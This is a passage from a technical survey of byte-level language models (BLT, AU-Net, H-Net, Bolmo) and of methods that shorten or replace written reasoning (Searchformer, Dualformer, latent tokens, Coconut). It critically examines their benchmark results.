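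Pagnoni and colleagues tested the trade-off by comparing models with equal inference compute. A token model with 3.6 billion parameters and the Llama 2 tokenizer uses about as much compute per byte as a BLT with 5.2 billion parameters and 6-byte patches, or one with 6.6 billion and 8-byte patches. The token models did better with little training data, but BLT overtook them at about a trillion bytes, 2.5 times the optimal amount for the token model. For models about an eighth of the size, BLT took the lead at three times the optimal amount. Developers routinely train well past that point, so the result is relevant in practice, but it is based on two model sizes and measured in bits per byte.

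Although the two models are matched on inference compute, the one with 6.6 billion parameters takes up over 80% more memory than the one with 3.6 billion. The formula for inference compute leaves out the small entropy model, which has to run for every byte. With 100 million parameters, it would add about 0.2 billion operations per byte to a budget of 2.1 billion for the larger models and 0.31 billion for the smaller ones. A smaller entropy model would reduce this overhead, and the team found little benefit from going beyond 50 million parameters.

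Varying patch lengths also complicate the engineering. Two stretches of text with the same number of bytes can contain different numbers of patches, so the software has to repack each batch and pad or cut the byte sequences. The pattern of attention between bytes and patches also changes with every text, which requires special GPU code. The researchers concede that BLT may not yet match token models in actual running time, because existing software is optimized for tokens.

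### Later byte-level models

Another FAIR team, Videau and colleagues, built AU-Net, an autoregressive U-Net that splits text at spaces instead of using entropy. Its first stage processes bytes, the second keeps one vector per word, and optional further stages keep one for every two or four words. The deeper stages help predict words further ahead, but the output is still bytes. With about 8 billion parameters and two stages, AU-Net scored 51.1 on MMLU and 79.1 on HellaSwag, compared with 49.6 and 77.2 for a token model trained on the same data. It trained nearly as fast, at 41,000 bytes per second per GPU compared with 43,000.

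AU-Net also translated better than the token model from less common languages, especially those related to widely used ones. But in separate scaling runs, the token models scored higher on MMLU and grade-school maths up to the largest compute budget. Splitting at spaces doesn't work for Chinese, which is written without them, and AU-Net scored 28.0 on MMLU in Chinese, compared with 33.0 for the token model.

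H-Net, from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Cartesia AI, learns its boundaries together with the rest of the model. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, object that BLT depends on an external model to place them. H-Net computes a boundary score from two learned projections, q and k, of neighbouring encoder vectors:

pₜ = ½ · (1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁))

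A chunk starts where the two projections point in different enough directions to give a score of at least 0.5. A yes-or-no decision provides no gradient for training, so H-Net blends the vector of an uncertain chunk with the preceding ones, in proportion to the score. Another loss term keeps the average chunk length near a target.

Chunks can be grouped into larger chunks. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) explains that two stages, each aiming to make a sequence three times shorter, should together make it about nine times shorter, though H-Net's final chunks averaged about 7 bytes. The two-stage H-Net predicted text better than a token model with equal compute. On benchmarks, it matched a token model that used more compute and that the researchers describe as twice its size. The largest H-Nets in these tests had only 1.6 billion parameters.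 Hwang and colleagues found BLT too complex to set up as a baseline, so they compared H-Net with models that split at spaces instead.

Converting an existing token model takes less compute than training a BLT from scratch. Pagnoni and colleagues tried this by initializing BLT's latent transformer from Llama 3.1. After training on 220 billion tokens, the converted model scored 63.7 on MMLU, compared with 25.2 for a BLT trained from scratch on the same amount and 66.3 for Llama 3.1 itself. On ARC-Easy, though, it scored 66.6, below Llama's 83.4.

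The Allen Institute for AI's Bolmo converts an existing token model to bytes more smoothly. Minixhofer and colleagues first trained the byte-level parts to imitate the token model Olmo 3 7B, including its token boundaries. They then trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. When Bolmo reads a prompt, it looks one byte ahead to place a boundary, which largely removes BLT's disadvantage compared with BPE. Bolmo comes close to Olmo 3 overall and is much better at spelling tasks. BLT's weights are now public. Bolmo beat the 7-billion-parameter BLT by 16.5 points on science and technology questions, but this is weak evidence about the two architectures because Bolmo inherited Olmo 3's training. Minixhofer and colleagues also noted that all leading language models still used tokens.

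Slow generation is one reason. BLT's decoder runs once per byte, and each run has to load the decoder's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, propose three remedies, which they tested on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters:

- BLT-S lets the decoder continue past the end of a patch, for example to 8 or 16 bytes. The full model then checks the draft in one run and keeps everything up to the first mistake. If the software always picks the most probable byte, the output is the same as BLT's.
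- BLT-D also learns to fill in masked bytes, so it can write several bytes of a block at once. This is a form of diffusion, but it works on masked bytes instead of noisy vectors.
- BLT-DV drafts a block as BLT-D does and then checks it as BLT-S does.

Kallini and colleagues estimate that BLT-S loads up to 77% less data from memory than BLT, and BLT-DV up to 81% less. BLT-D with 16-byte blocks loads 87 to 92% less, but it writes worse code, and training it to fill in masked bytes lowered its MMLU score from 41.2 to 37.1. The memory estimates come from counting how often each part of the model runs, assuming the model serves few users at once. The team did not time the models and left an optimized implementation to future work.

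## From Searchformer to latent tokens: shortening written reasoning

The Byte Latent Transformer still has to write out its steps when a problem needs them, and written steps can run to thousands of tokens. Between February 2024 and February 2025, DiJia Su, Yuandong Tian and Qinqing Zheng worked on three FAIR projects that tried to shorten them. Searchformer learns to write shorter searches, Dualformer is trained on searches with parts missing, and the third project replaces the beginning of a written solution with latent tokens.

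### Writing a search down

A∗ (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route through a maze. It keeps a list, called the frontier, of cells it has reached but not yet examined. For each cell n, it records c(n), the number of steps from the start, and h(n), an estimate of the steps left to the goal. In a maze, h(n) is the distance to the goal ignoring the walls. A∗ always examines the frontier cell with the lowest c(n) + h(n), then adds that cell's open neighbours to the frontier. Because h(n) never overestimates the steps left, the route A∗ finds is always a shortest one.

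Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A∗*, logged each of these operations as tokens. The word "create" marks a cell that joins the frontier, and "close" marks a cell that A∗ examines. The cell's two coordinates follow, then its c and its h. Take a 3 × 3 maze with the start at (2, 0), the goal at (0, 1) and walls at (1, 0) and (1, 2):

| Tokens | What A∗ does |
|---|---|
| create 2 0 c0 c3 | puts the start on the frontier |
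| close 2 0 c0 c3 | examines it |
| create 2 1 c1 c2 | adds its only open neighbour |
| close 2 1 c1 c2 | examines that cell |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | adds one new neighbour |
| create 2 2 c2 c3 | adds the other |
| close 1 1 c2 c1 | examines the one with the lower total (3 against 5) |
| create 0 1 c3 c0 | reaches the goal |
| close 0 1 c3 c0 | examines it and stops |

These nine entries form the trace, which takes 45 tokens. The route takes another 12: "plan 2 0, plan 2 1, plan 1 1, plan 0 1".

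The team trained small transformers from scratch, using only such sequences. An encoder reads the maze layout, and a decoder writes the trace and then the route. For comparison, the team trained other models to write only the route. When A∗ broke ties in a fixed way, the trace models exactly reproduced its output of thousands of tokens on more than 90% of the test mazes. They also found shortest routes more often than larger route-only models trained on ten times as many examples.

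### Learning from its own shorter searches

The harder test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A∗ broke ties at random when solving these puzzles, so the same puzzle could have many correct traces, some shorter by chance. A model trained on this data also produces varied traces.

Lehnert and colleagues used this variety to shorten the search. They had the model write 32 answers to each training puzzle and picked the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution. If it was shorter than the original A∗ trace, it took that trace's place in the training data. They then fine-tuned the model on the new data and repeated the process twice. The fine-tuned model is Searchformer. These are the results on 200 unseen puzzles, for models with about 45 million parameters unless the table gives another size:

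| Model | Solved | Solved optimally | A∗ trace length ÷ model's shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 90.3% | 86.8% | – |
| Trained on A∗ traces | 92.5% | 90.8% | 0.92 |
| Searchformer, round 1 | 95.5% | 93.5% | 1.06 |
| Searchformer, round 2 | 96.0% | 93.4% | 1.18 |
| Searchformer, round 3 | 95.5% | 93.7% | 1.34 |
| Solution only, about 750 million parameters | 96.5% | 92.2% | – |

Nearly all the gain in accuracy came in the first round, and the later rounds mainly shortened the traces. On puzzles the final model solved optimally, its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than A∗'s. The scoring is lenient, because a puzzle counts as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeds. The difference between the final Searchformer and the much larger solution-only model is within the margin of error.

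Fewer search steps don't mean less computation, since the decoder must run once for every token. Lehnert and colleagues concede that simple solvers handle these puzzles easily. Notably, though, a model trained to imitate an algorithm came to produce shorter searches than the algorithm itself. Choosing the shortest of 32 traces favours lucky tie-breaks, and the model presumably learned to recognize some of the situations in which they shorten the search. But the selection rule checked only the final solution, not whether A∗ could have carried out the search in the trace, so the model could also have learned to leave steps out.

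### Dualformer: training with parts missing

Sampling millions of answers to find shorter ones is expensive. Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Dualformer*, shortened the traces directly by deleting parts of them during training, at one of four levels. In the small maze:

| Level | What the software deletes | What remains | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | nothing | all nine entries | 45 |
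| 1 | "close" entries | five "create" entries with costs | 25 |
| 2 | costs as well | create 2 0, create 2 1, create 1 1, create 2 2, create 0 1 | 15 |
| 3 | also a random 30% of "create" entries | for example, create 2 0, create 1 1, create 2 2, create 0 1 | 12 |
| 4 | the whole trace | only the route | 0 |

The software picks a level at random each time it uses an example. For mazes, it kept the full trace 45% of the time, used each of levels 1 to 3 about 17% of the time, and used level 4 the remaining 5%.

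Because the model trains on answers with and without traces, a user can choose between them. If the answer starts with the word "plan", the model goes straight to the route (fast mode). If it starts with "create", the model writes a trace first (slow mode). Without either word, the model chooses for itself (auto mode). These are the results on 1,000 mazes of 30 × 30 cells, again with 64 attempts at each:

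| Model | Shortest route at least once | At least three times | Average trace length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route only | 30.0% | 26.0% | 0 |
| Full traces | 93.3% | 82.4% | 1,538 |
| Dualformer, fast | 80.0% | 66.0% | 0 |
| Dualformer, slow | 97.6% | 93.2% | 854 |
| Dualformer, auto | 96.6% | 92.1% | 617 |
| 90% full traces, 10% route only: fast | 76.9% | 65.8% | 0 |
| 90% full traces, 10% route only: slow | 97.7% | 95.0% | 1,720 |

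The last two rows show an ablation, a version of the system without one of its parts. This model trained on full traces and bare routes but not on partly deleted traces. On these mazes the 10% mixture is slightly more accurate than Dualformer in slow mode, although Su and colleagues write that Dualformer beats all such mixtures. Occasionally leaving out the whole trace is thus enough to raise accuracy here. Doing so also accounts for most of the improvement in fast mode, so training on written searches helps a model even when it answers without one. The partial deletions mainly shorten the traces. In Sokoban they also improve accuracy. The 10% mixture found an optimal solution to 88.6% of puzzles in slow mode, compared with 92.9% for full traces and 94.5% for Dualformer.

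But a trace can be shorter even when the search is not. Level 2 cuts the example from 45 tokens to 15 but still lists every cell that A∗ reached. A model that copied the training mix exactly would average about 30 tokens for this maze, a third fewer than the full trace. Dualformer's maze traces were 44 to 51% shorter than the full-trace model's, so much of the saving could come from briefer notation. Copying the mix can't explain the Sokoban result, because nearly three quarters of the training traces were complete, yet the average fell from 3,600 tokens to 1,482. The model must either use the brief notation more often than the training data does or search less.

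Su and colleagues also reran Searchformer's three rounds of fine-tuning on Sokoban. After this, the model's traces still averaged 3,283 tokens, more than twice as long as Dualformer's. Both models found an optimal solution to 94.5% of the puzzles at least once. Searchformer was more consistent, finding one at least three times on 91.4% of the puzzles, compared with 87.6% for Dualformer, but its fine-tuning required 9.6 million sampled answers.

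Neither project shows that a model has learned to search in general. A Dualformer trained on mazes with walls in 30 to 50% of cells solved every test maze in that range. It solved 72% of mazes with 60% walls and none with 10 or 20% walls, although mazes with fewer walls should be easier. Su and colleagues suspect that the descriptions of these emptier mazes were too short for the model, since a description lists the walls.

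For mathematics, the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, each with four detailed solutions written by a larger Llama model. They deleted each step of a solution with a fixed probability. Llama's accuracy with written steps rose from 19.7% to at most 20.5%, and Mistral's from 16.9% to at most 18.6%. With 5,000 test problems, Llama's gain could easily be due to chance. Deleting 40% of the steps made Llama's solutions only 11% shorter.

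### Turning text into latent tokens

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Token Assorted*, replaced part of the written reasoning instead of deleting it. They first trained a vector-quantized autoencoder. The encoder turns a chunk of 16 tokens into one vector, x̄. The software swaps x̄ for the nearest codebook entry, e, whose number is the latent token. The decoder then tries to reproduce the 16 tokens from e and a summary of the problem. For a single chunk, the loss is

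L = −log p(chunk | e, problem) + ‖sg[x̄] − e‖² + β‖x̄ − sg[e]‖²

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the other two, sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The second term therefore moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the third, weighted by β, moves the encoder's output towards the entry. Choosing the nearest entry has no gradient, so training passes the decoder's gradient straight to the encoder.

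The codebook had 64 entries for logic puzzles, 512 for mazes and 1,024 for mathematics. A choice among 1,024 entries carries 10 bits, while 16 tokens of ordinary text take nearly 60 bits at the 0.83 bits per byte of a 1-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer. Mathematical solutions may be more predictable than ordinary text, and the decoder also receives the problem as input, but a code probably preserves the kind of step better than the exact numbers. Su and colleagues suggest that opaque reasoning is less of a safety concern here because the decoder can turn codes back into text.

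The second stage trains a language model on solutions that begin with codes and continue in text. Suppose the software replaces the first 32 tokens of the small maze's trace, and the two codes are 417 and 88 (numbers invented for illustration). The trace becomes

⟨417⟩ ⟨88⟩ 1 c2 c1 create 0 1 c3 c0 close 0 1 c3 c0

This has 15 tokens, plus two that mark where the codes begin and end. Dualformer's level 2 is about as short, but it still lists every cell. Here the codes replace the first six entries and part of the seventh. The models' own answers also switch from codes to text partway through a step. Asked how many ways there are to choose 2 things from 15, one model wrote five codes, then an equals sign and a fraction of factorials.

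### Why the amount varies

A pretrained Llama model was trained on trillions of text tokens but none of these codes, so it has to learn what they mean during fine-tuning. Su and colleagues made this easier by varying how much text they replaced. For each example, they picked a limit of between 0 and 256 tokens, then replaced a random multiple of 16 tokens up to that limit. Under this schedule, about 23% of examples keep all their text, and the average example has about 73 tokens replaced. The model therefore learns the codes alongside familiar text, which Su and colleagues describe as an anchor, and still practices reasoning in words.

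The method did very well on synthetic puzzles. The maze in these tests has coloured keys and locked doors, and it counts as solved if any of ten attempts reaches the goal. ProntoQA and ProsQA are sets of logic puzzles, the second of them harder. The average number of tokens written is in brackets:

| Training | Maze with keys | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3% (645) | 93.8% (3) | 76.7% (8) |
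| Written steps | 43% (1,312) | 98.8% (93) | 77.5% (49) |
| Latent tokens and text | 62.8% (375) | 100% (8) | 96.2% (11) |

On the logic puzzles, codes seem to have replaced nearly all the reasoning text. On the maze, they can explain only part of the reduction in length. Replacing 256 tokens with 16 codes shortens an output by 240 tokens, but the outputs were more than 900 tokens shorter. They were also shorter than the answer-only model's outputs, so the model must have written less ordinary text as well.

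For mathematics, the team fine-tuned three Llama models on MetaMathQA, which has 395,000 worked solutions based on MATH and GSM8k. They also trained the largest one on DART-MATH, a dataset that concentrates on difficult problems. The average covers seven tests, and each cell gives the result for written steps first and for latent tokens second:

| Model and training data | MATH (%) | GSM8k (%) | Average (%) | Tokens per answer |
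|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MetaMathQA | 10.5 / 14.7 | 42.7 / 48.7 | 14.1 / 17.8 | 655 / 518 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MetaMathQA | 21.9 / 26.1 | 69.7 / 73.8 | 25.2 / 28.1 | 643 / 514 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MetaMathQA | 32.9 / 37.2 | 80.1 / 84.1 | 33.4 / 37.9 | 579 / 514 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DART-MATH | 43.1 / 43.2 | 84.5 / 83.9 | 40.4 / 40.8 | 529 / 453 |

The abstract highlights a gain of 13.3 points on questions from the 2023 Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam. That test has only 30 questions, so the gain is four more correct answers. Without that test, the 8B model's average gain with MetaMathQA falls from 4.5 points to about 3. With DART-MATH, which gives a much stronger baseline, accuracy barely improves, but the answers are still about 14% shorter.

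### Compression, dropping or new symbols

Latent tokens could help because they compress the reasoning, because hiding part of each solution works as regularization (keeping the model from relying too much on the exact training text), or simply because the model has new symbols to compute with. Su and colleagues compared several other kinds of training on MetaMathQA. These are the average scores on the seven tests:

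| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 14.1 | 25.2 | 33.4 |
| Pause tokens added | 2.1 | 14.8 | 25.9 |
| Steps gradually deleted, no codes | 7.7 | 11.7 | 18.3 |
| Steps gradually replaced with codes | 7.8 | 10.9 | 15.8 |
| All steps replaced with codes | 5.6 | 11.8 | 15.0 |
| Random chunks replaced | 15.1 | 20.5 | 36.3 |
| Random amount replaced from the start | 17.8 | 28.1 | 37.9 |

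(Some of the published averages for the two smaller models don't quite match the individual scores, but correcting them would not change the order of the last two rows or their position relative to written steps.)

New symbols alone don't explain the gain, because pause tokens made every model worse. The control is imperfect, since a pause token is one symbol with no content, while the codebook has 1,024 entries that depend on the text.

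Compression alone doesn't explain it either. When codes replaced all the steps, the 8B model lost more than half its accuracy. Replacing steps gradually worked no better than deleting them gradually, which suggests that the model got little useful information from the codes under this kind of training.

The two successful methods for the 8B model both use random mixing. Su and colleagues think replacing text from the start is easier to learn because the pattern is fixed. That may be true of the 3B model, which did worse with random chunks than with ordinary text. For the 8B model, the advantage of replacing text from the start comes entirely from the 30 Gaokao questions. On the other six tests, random chunks average 39.7 and the team's method averages 39.2.

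These results point towards regularization, but Su and colleagues did not report a model trained with random amounts of text deleted from the start and no codes in their place. The closest evidence is Dualformer's mathematics test, where random deletion improved MATH scores by at most 0.8 points for Llama and 1.7 for Mistral. Latent tokens improved MATH scores by about 4 points with MetaMathQA, so the codes may contribute more than dropping text does. But the training data and baselines differed, and with DART-MATH, latent tokens improved MATH scores by 0.1 points. The evidence that latent tokens shorten answers without losing accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make models better at mathematics.

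### Whether the written steps have to be right

Later tests on maze models suggest that a model depends less on each step than A∗ does, so deleting or compressing steps may not do serious damage. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), researchers trained models on correct A∗ traces with correct routes, then used a program to check whether each new trace was a valid search. The correlation between valid traces and correct routes weakened as the problems got harder.

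*Position* (2025), which argues against treating such traces as thinking, reports that further training with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions made models more accurate but did not necessarily make their traces more valid. Accuracy rose even in models that had been trained on irrelevant traces swapped in from elsewhere, though the traces these models produced were still rarely valid.

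These models are small and handle a single kind of task, and a wrong line of arithmetic may do more harm than an invalid search step. Still, if a model can reach the right route after an invalid search, shortening the trace may reduce accuracy only slightly. A readable trace such as Searchformer's may also be a poor guide to how the model found its route.

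## Coconut: replacing written steps with hidden states

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input. By the end of training, no written steps are left. Latent tokens instead shorten a solution by replacing some of its text with codes from a fixed list, which Coconut doesn't use. Hao and colleagues last revised the Coconut paper in August 2026.

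### Latent mode

A Coconut model switches between two modes. In language mode it works like any other language model. A marker token after the question opens latent mode, and a second marker closes it. If the opening marker is at position i and the closing marker at position j, the input at a position t between them is

Eₜ = [e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, hₜ₋₁]

The embeddings of the question and the opening marker come first. Then comes hᵢ, the last hidden state at the marker, followed by the hidden state that the model computed from hᵢ, and so on. Each of these vectors is a continuous thought. When latent mode ends, the software goes back to appending token embeddings:

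Eₜ = [e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, …, hⱼ₋₂, e(xⱼ), …, e(xₜ)]

(The paper prints hⱼ₋₁ as the last thought, which would make the sequence one entry too long.)

Coconut needs no extra layer to convert the vectors, because GPT-2's hidden states and embeddings both have 768 numbers. The hidden states have also been through the model's final normalization layer, which stops them from being too large. Latent mode doesn't use the output layer. Researchers can still apply that layer to a thought to see which tokens score highest, but the model isn't trained to make the result readable.

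Hao and colleagues tested two ways of determining when to end latent mode. They trained a small classifier to predict the end from the thoughts, and they tried always using the same number of thoughts. Both methods worked about equally well, so the researchers used a fixed number.

### Stepwise internalization

Nobody knows what a good continuous thought looks like, so there are no examples to train on. Hao and colleagues adapted a curriculum called stepwise internalization, which Deng, Choi and Shieber described in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). It teaches models to answer without written steps by gradually deleting the steps during training.

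One of their examples is 12 × 34. They write numbers with the last digit first, so the partial products 48 and 360 become "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer, 408, becomes "8 0 4". At stage 0, the model learns to write all six tokens of working and then the answer. At stage 1, the first "8" is gone, and the model has to continue from the question straight to "4 + 0 6 3". Each stage removes one more token, until at stage 6 the answer directly follows the question. For a question x, working z₁ … zₘ and answer y, the loss at training step t is

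L = −log P(y, zₛ₊₁ … zₘ | x), where s = min(⌊Δ · t/T⌋, m)

Here T is the number of training steps in an epoch (one pass through the data), and Δ is the number of tokens to remove per epoch.

This kind of training is unstable because each removal changes the task abruptly. The optimizer, which sets the size of each update, relies on running estimates from earlier gradients, and those estimates become misleading when the task changes. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimizer at every removal. About 2% of the time, they also removed extra tokens ahead of schedule, which gave the model some practice at the next stage. In their multiplication tests, training failed when either measure was left out. It also failed when they removed 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8. Even with both measures and the slower removal rate, one of two runs that differed only in their random seed never learned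 to multiply nine-digit numbers.

When the method worked, the smallest GPT-2 multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. The same model trained only on questions and answers got 29% with four-digit numbers. On GSM8k, the model scored 30% with the method, compared with 13% for answer-only training and 41% with written steps.

In the earlier *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict the hidden states that another model produced while writing its steps. If a solution could begin with either "30 + 25" or "25 + 30", squared error pulled the prediction towards the average of two hidden states, just as it pulls Base-LCM's prediction towards the midpoint between two sentence vectors. To avoid this, they had the model predict several candidate vectors with a probability for each. Stepwise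 internalization doesn't have this problem because it has no target vectors.

### The Coconut curriculum

Coconut replaces written steps with continuous thoughts, one whole step at a time. At stage k, k × c thoughts replace the first k steps, where c is the number of thoughts per step. The loss covers only the remaining steps and the answer.

Training adjusts a thought only to improve the model's prediction of the text that follows, so the thought doesn't have to preserve the step it replaces. Hao and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because the model may find a better representation of a step than human language. Latent tokens lack this freedom because their decoder learns to restore the original words.

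For GSM8k, c is 2. One of the training problems asks how much John pays per year to have his grass cut. The grass grows from 2 inches to 4 at half an inch per month, and each cut costs $100. The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 / 0.5 = 4, 12 / 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. Over the course of training, this example changes as follows:

| Stage | Epochs | What comes after the question | Forward passes |
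|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | four written steps, answer | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 thoughts, last three steps, answer | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 thoughts, last two steps, answer | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 thoughts, last step, answer | 7 |
| Final | the rest, up to 50 in total | 6 thoughts, answer | 7 |

The final stage adds no thoughts and removes any remaining written steps, which affects problems with more than three steps. A ten-step solution would lose seven steps at once. For the two logic datasets, c is 1, and six stages of five epochs each remove at most six steps.

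The Coconut paper describes resetting the optimizer at each new training stage, but according to *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026), the published code resets it more often, at every epoch.

### Why training is slow

In ordinary training, all the input tokens are available in advance, so the model can process every position of a solution in a single forward pass. Coconut can't do this, because the model has to produce each thought before using it as the next input. The first pass processes the question and produces thought 1, the second uses thought 1 to produce thought 2, and so on. With six thoughts, the model needs six passes to produce them and a seventh to compute the loss on the text. Training then backpropagates the error through all seven passes.

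The software can store intermediate results from earlier passes, so it doesn't repeat arithmetic. But each middle pass then handles one new position per example, and GPUs are efficient only when they process many positions together. The thoughts must also line up across a batch. In a replication, *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) describes padding shorter questions on the left so that every example reaches its first thought at the same position.

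*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* reports that training a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters took about 83 GPU-hours for GSM8k and 36 for ProsQA. That is little compute by current standards, but the number of passes grows with the number of thoughts, so training a model that needed thousands of thoughts would take far more.

*The Temporal Residual* (2026) offers a workaround for training a related design, which feeds the last hidden state back at every token. Exact training would need one pass per token. Instead, the model makes six passes, each processing all tokens together and using the previous pass's hidden states, shifted by one position. The results approach those of the exact calculation. Only the last two passes contribute to the gradient, which saves memory.

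### Three sets of problems

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school math word problems. A standard solution takes two to eight calculations, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). The set is too small for this kind of training, so Hao and colleagues trained on 385,620 problems that GPT-4 had generated for the 2023 distillation experiments, with each solution cut down to its equations. They tested on GSM8k's 1,319 original test problems.

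ProntoQA comes from Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. Software generates each problem, which consists of a small set of categories and rules and a statement to judge true or false. The version used for Coconut has invented words, so that a model can't answer from general knowledge. In one problem, Stella is a zumpus, zumpuses are gorpuses, gorpuses are rompuses, rompuses are yumpuses, every yumpus is a lorpus and every lorpus is floral. "Stella is not floral" is therefore false. Other sentences about Stella's categories are distractions. When Saparov and He tested GPT-3 models on ProntoQA, the models' individual deductions were usually valid. But when several valid deductions were possible, the models sometimes chose the wrong one and then often failed to complete the proof.

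Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to make that choice harder. Its rules form a network in which a category can belong to several others. A typical question is "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" Tom is a terpus and a dumpus, and every terpus is a fompus, a gerpus, a brimpus and a lorpus. Only some of these lead to "lempus", and the shortest route is through "brimpus". On average, a problem has 23 nodes, 36 links and a shortest path of 3.8 steps. The software builds one group of categories from Tom and another from a separate starting point, and takes the wrong answer from the second group. It keeps the two groups similar in size to prevent shortcuts. ProsQA has 17,886 training problems and 500 test problems, and ProntoQA has 9,000 and 800. Guessing would score about 50% on either dataset.

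### Baselines

All the models in the main comparison start from pretrained GPT-2. The chain-of-thought baseline trains on full written solutions, and the no-reasoning baseline trains on questions and answers alone. A third baseline is stepwise internalization, whose GSM8k score is copied from Deng and colleagues.

The fourth uses pause tokens, which Goyal, Ji and colleagues introduced in *Think before you speak* (2023). A pause token is a single learned embedding repeated several times after the question. The model's output is ignored at every pause position except the last. The pauses give the model more positions to compute in but don't add depth.

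Goyal and colleagues found clear gains when a model was trained with pause tokens in both pretraining and fine-tuning. With a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points on SQuAD, a question-answering test, but only from 7.5% to 8.5% on GSM8k. Adding the tokens only in fine-tuning helped less, and it lowered accuracy on GSM8k. GPT-2 was pretrained without pause tokens, so Hao and colleagues' baseline is the weaker, fine-tuning-only form of the method.

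They also trained three variants of Coconut. One skips the curriculum and starts with the final stage. Another follows the curriculum but has no thoughts, so the text simply disappears. The third follows the curriculum with pause tokens where the thoughts would be. These are the accuracies, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets:

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
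| Chain of thought | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| No reasoning | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Stepwise internalization | 30.0% (2.2) | 99.8% (3.0) | 98.2% (8.2) |
| Pause tokens | 16.4% (2.2) | 77.7% (3.0) | 75.9% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Coconut without curriculum | 14.4% (8.2) | 52.4% (9.0) | 76.1% (14.2) |
| Curriculum without thoughts | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |
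| Curriculum with pause tokens | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |

The token counts include Coconut's six thoughts but not the pauses, which the model can process all at once. Coconut was about three times as fast as chain of thought on GSM8k (0.09 seconds per problem against 0.26) and ProsQA (0.15 against 0.47), and nearly eight times as fast on ProntoQA.

### ProsQA: a gain from the curriculum

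The thoughts contribute little to the paper's most striking result, Coconut's score of 97.0% on ProsQA against 77.5% for chain of thought. The curriculum without any thoughts reaches 95.5%, which accounts for 18.8 of the 20.3 points between Coconut and the no-reasoning baseline. Pause tokens add 1.1 points, and replacing them with hidden states adds 0.4, or two questions out of 500. Stepwise internalization, which also has no thoughts, scores higher than Coconut, at 98.2%.

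An independent replication by Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found similar results. Their GPT-2 models scored 98.0% with Coconut, 95.4% with the pause-token variant and 79.0% with chain of thought. The gap between Coconut and the pause-token variant is a little wider here, but still small compared with the gap between either one and chain of thought. On ProntoQA, every version with the full curriculum scores at least 99.8%, so that benchmark can't distinguish the methods.

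Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the variants without thoughts do well on the two logic tasks, and they suggest that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck there. That seems right, since the average path in ProsQA has fewer than four steps, and a twelve-layer model may well be able to follow it in one pass. The no-reasoning baseline has the same twelve layers but gets only 76.7%, presumably because it wasn't trained on the steps. Dualformer showed a similar effect in mazes, where training on written searches improved the model's answers even when it didn't write out a search.

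Chain of thought does barely better on ProsQA than answering directly, probably because the written solutions contain only the steps on the correct path. To write "Tom is a terpus", the model must already know which of Tom's categories leads to the answer, and it has no chance to go back. In one of the paper's examples, the chain-of-thought model reached a dead end and then invented a rule to get out of it. A model trained to write out its whole search, including dead ends, might do better. Searchformer learned from such records, but Hao and colleagues didn't try this on ProsQA, so their result is stronger evidence against short, direct solutions than against written reasoning in general.

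Another proposed explanation for Coconut's success on ProsQA is that a continuous thought can keep track of several possible paths at once. The benchmark scores can't confirm this, because models without continuous thoughts score almost as high. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) argues that a trained Coconut doesn't need its thoughts to solve ProsQA. Causal tests are needed to check that claim.

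### GSM8k: a gain from the thoughts

The GSM8k results are much better evidence for continuous thoughts. Coconut scores 17.6 points above the no-reasoning baseline. Here the curriculum accounts for only 5.1 of those points, pause tokens add 2.5, and hidden states add the remaining 10.0. Aswal and colleagues again found a similar pattern, with 35.7% for Coconut and 26.4% for pause tokens.

Hao and colleagues attribute this to depth, which thoughts add just as written tokens do. With six thoughts and a final pass, GPT-2 can perform up to 84 layer operations in sequence before the first word of its answer, compared with twelve when it uses pause tokens. The researchers argue that the extra depth matters more for mathematics problems than for the logic puzzles because the mathematics requires more understanding of context and more computation. They also report that decoding the first thought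 often gives an intermediate value in the calculation.

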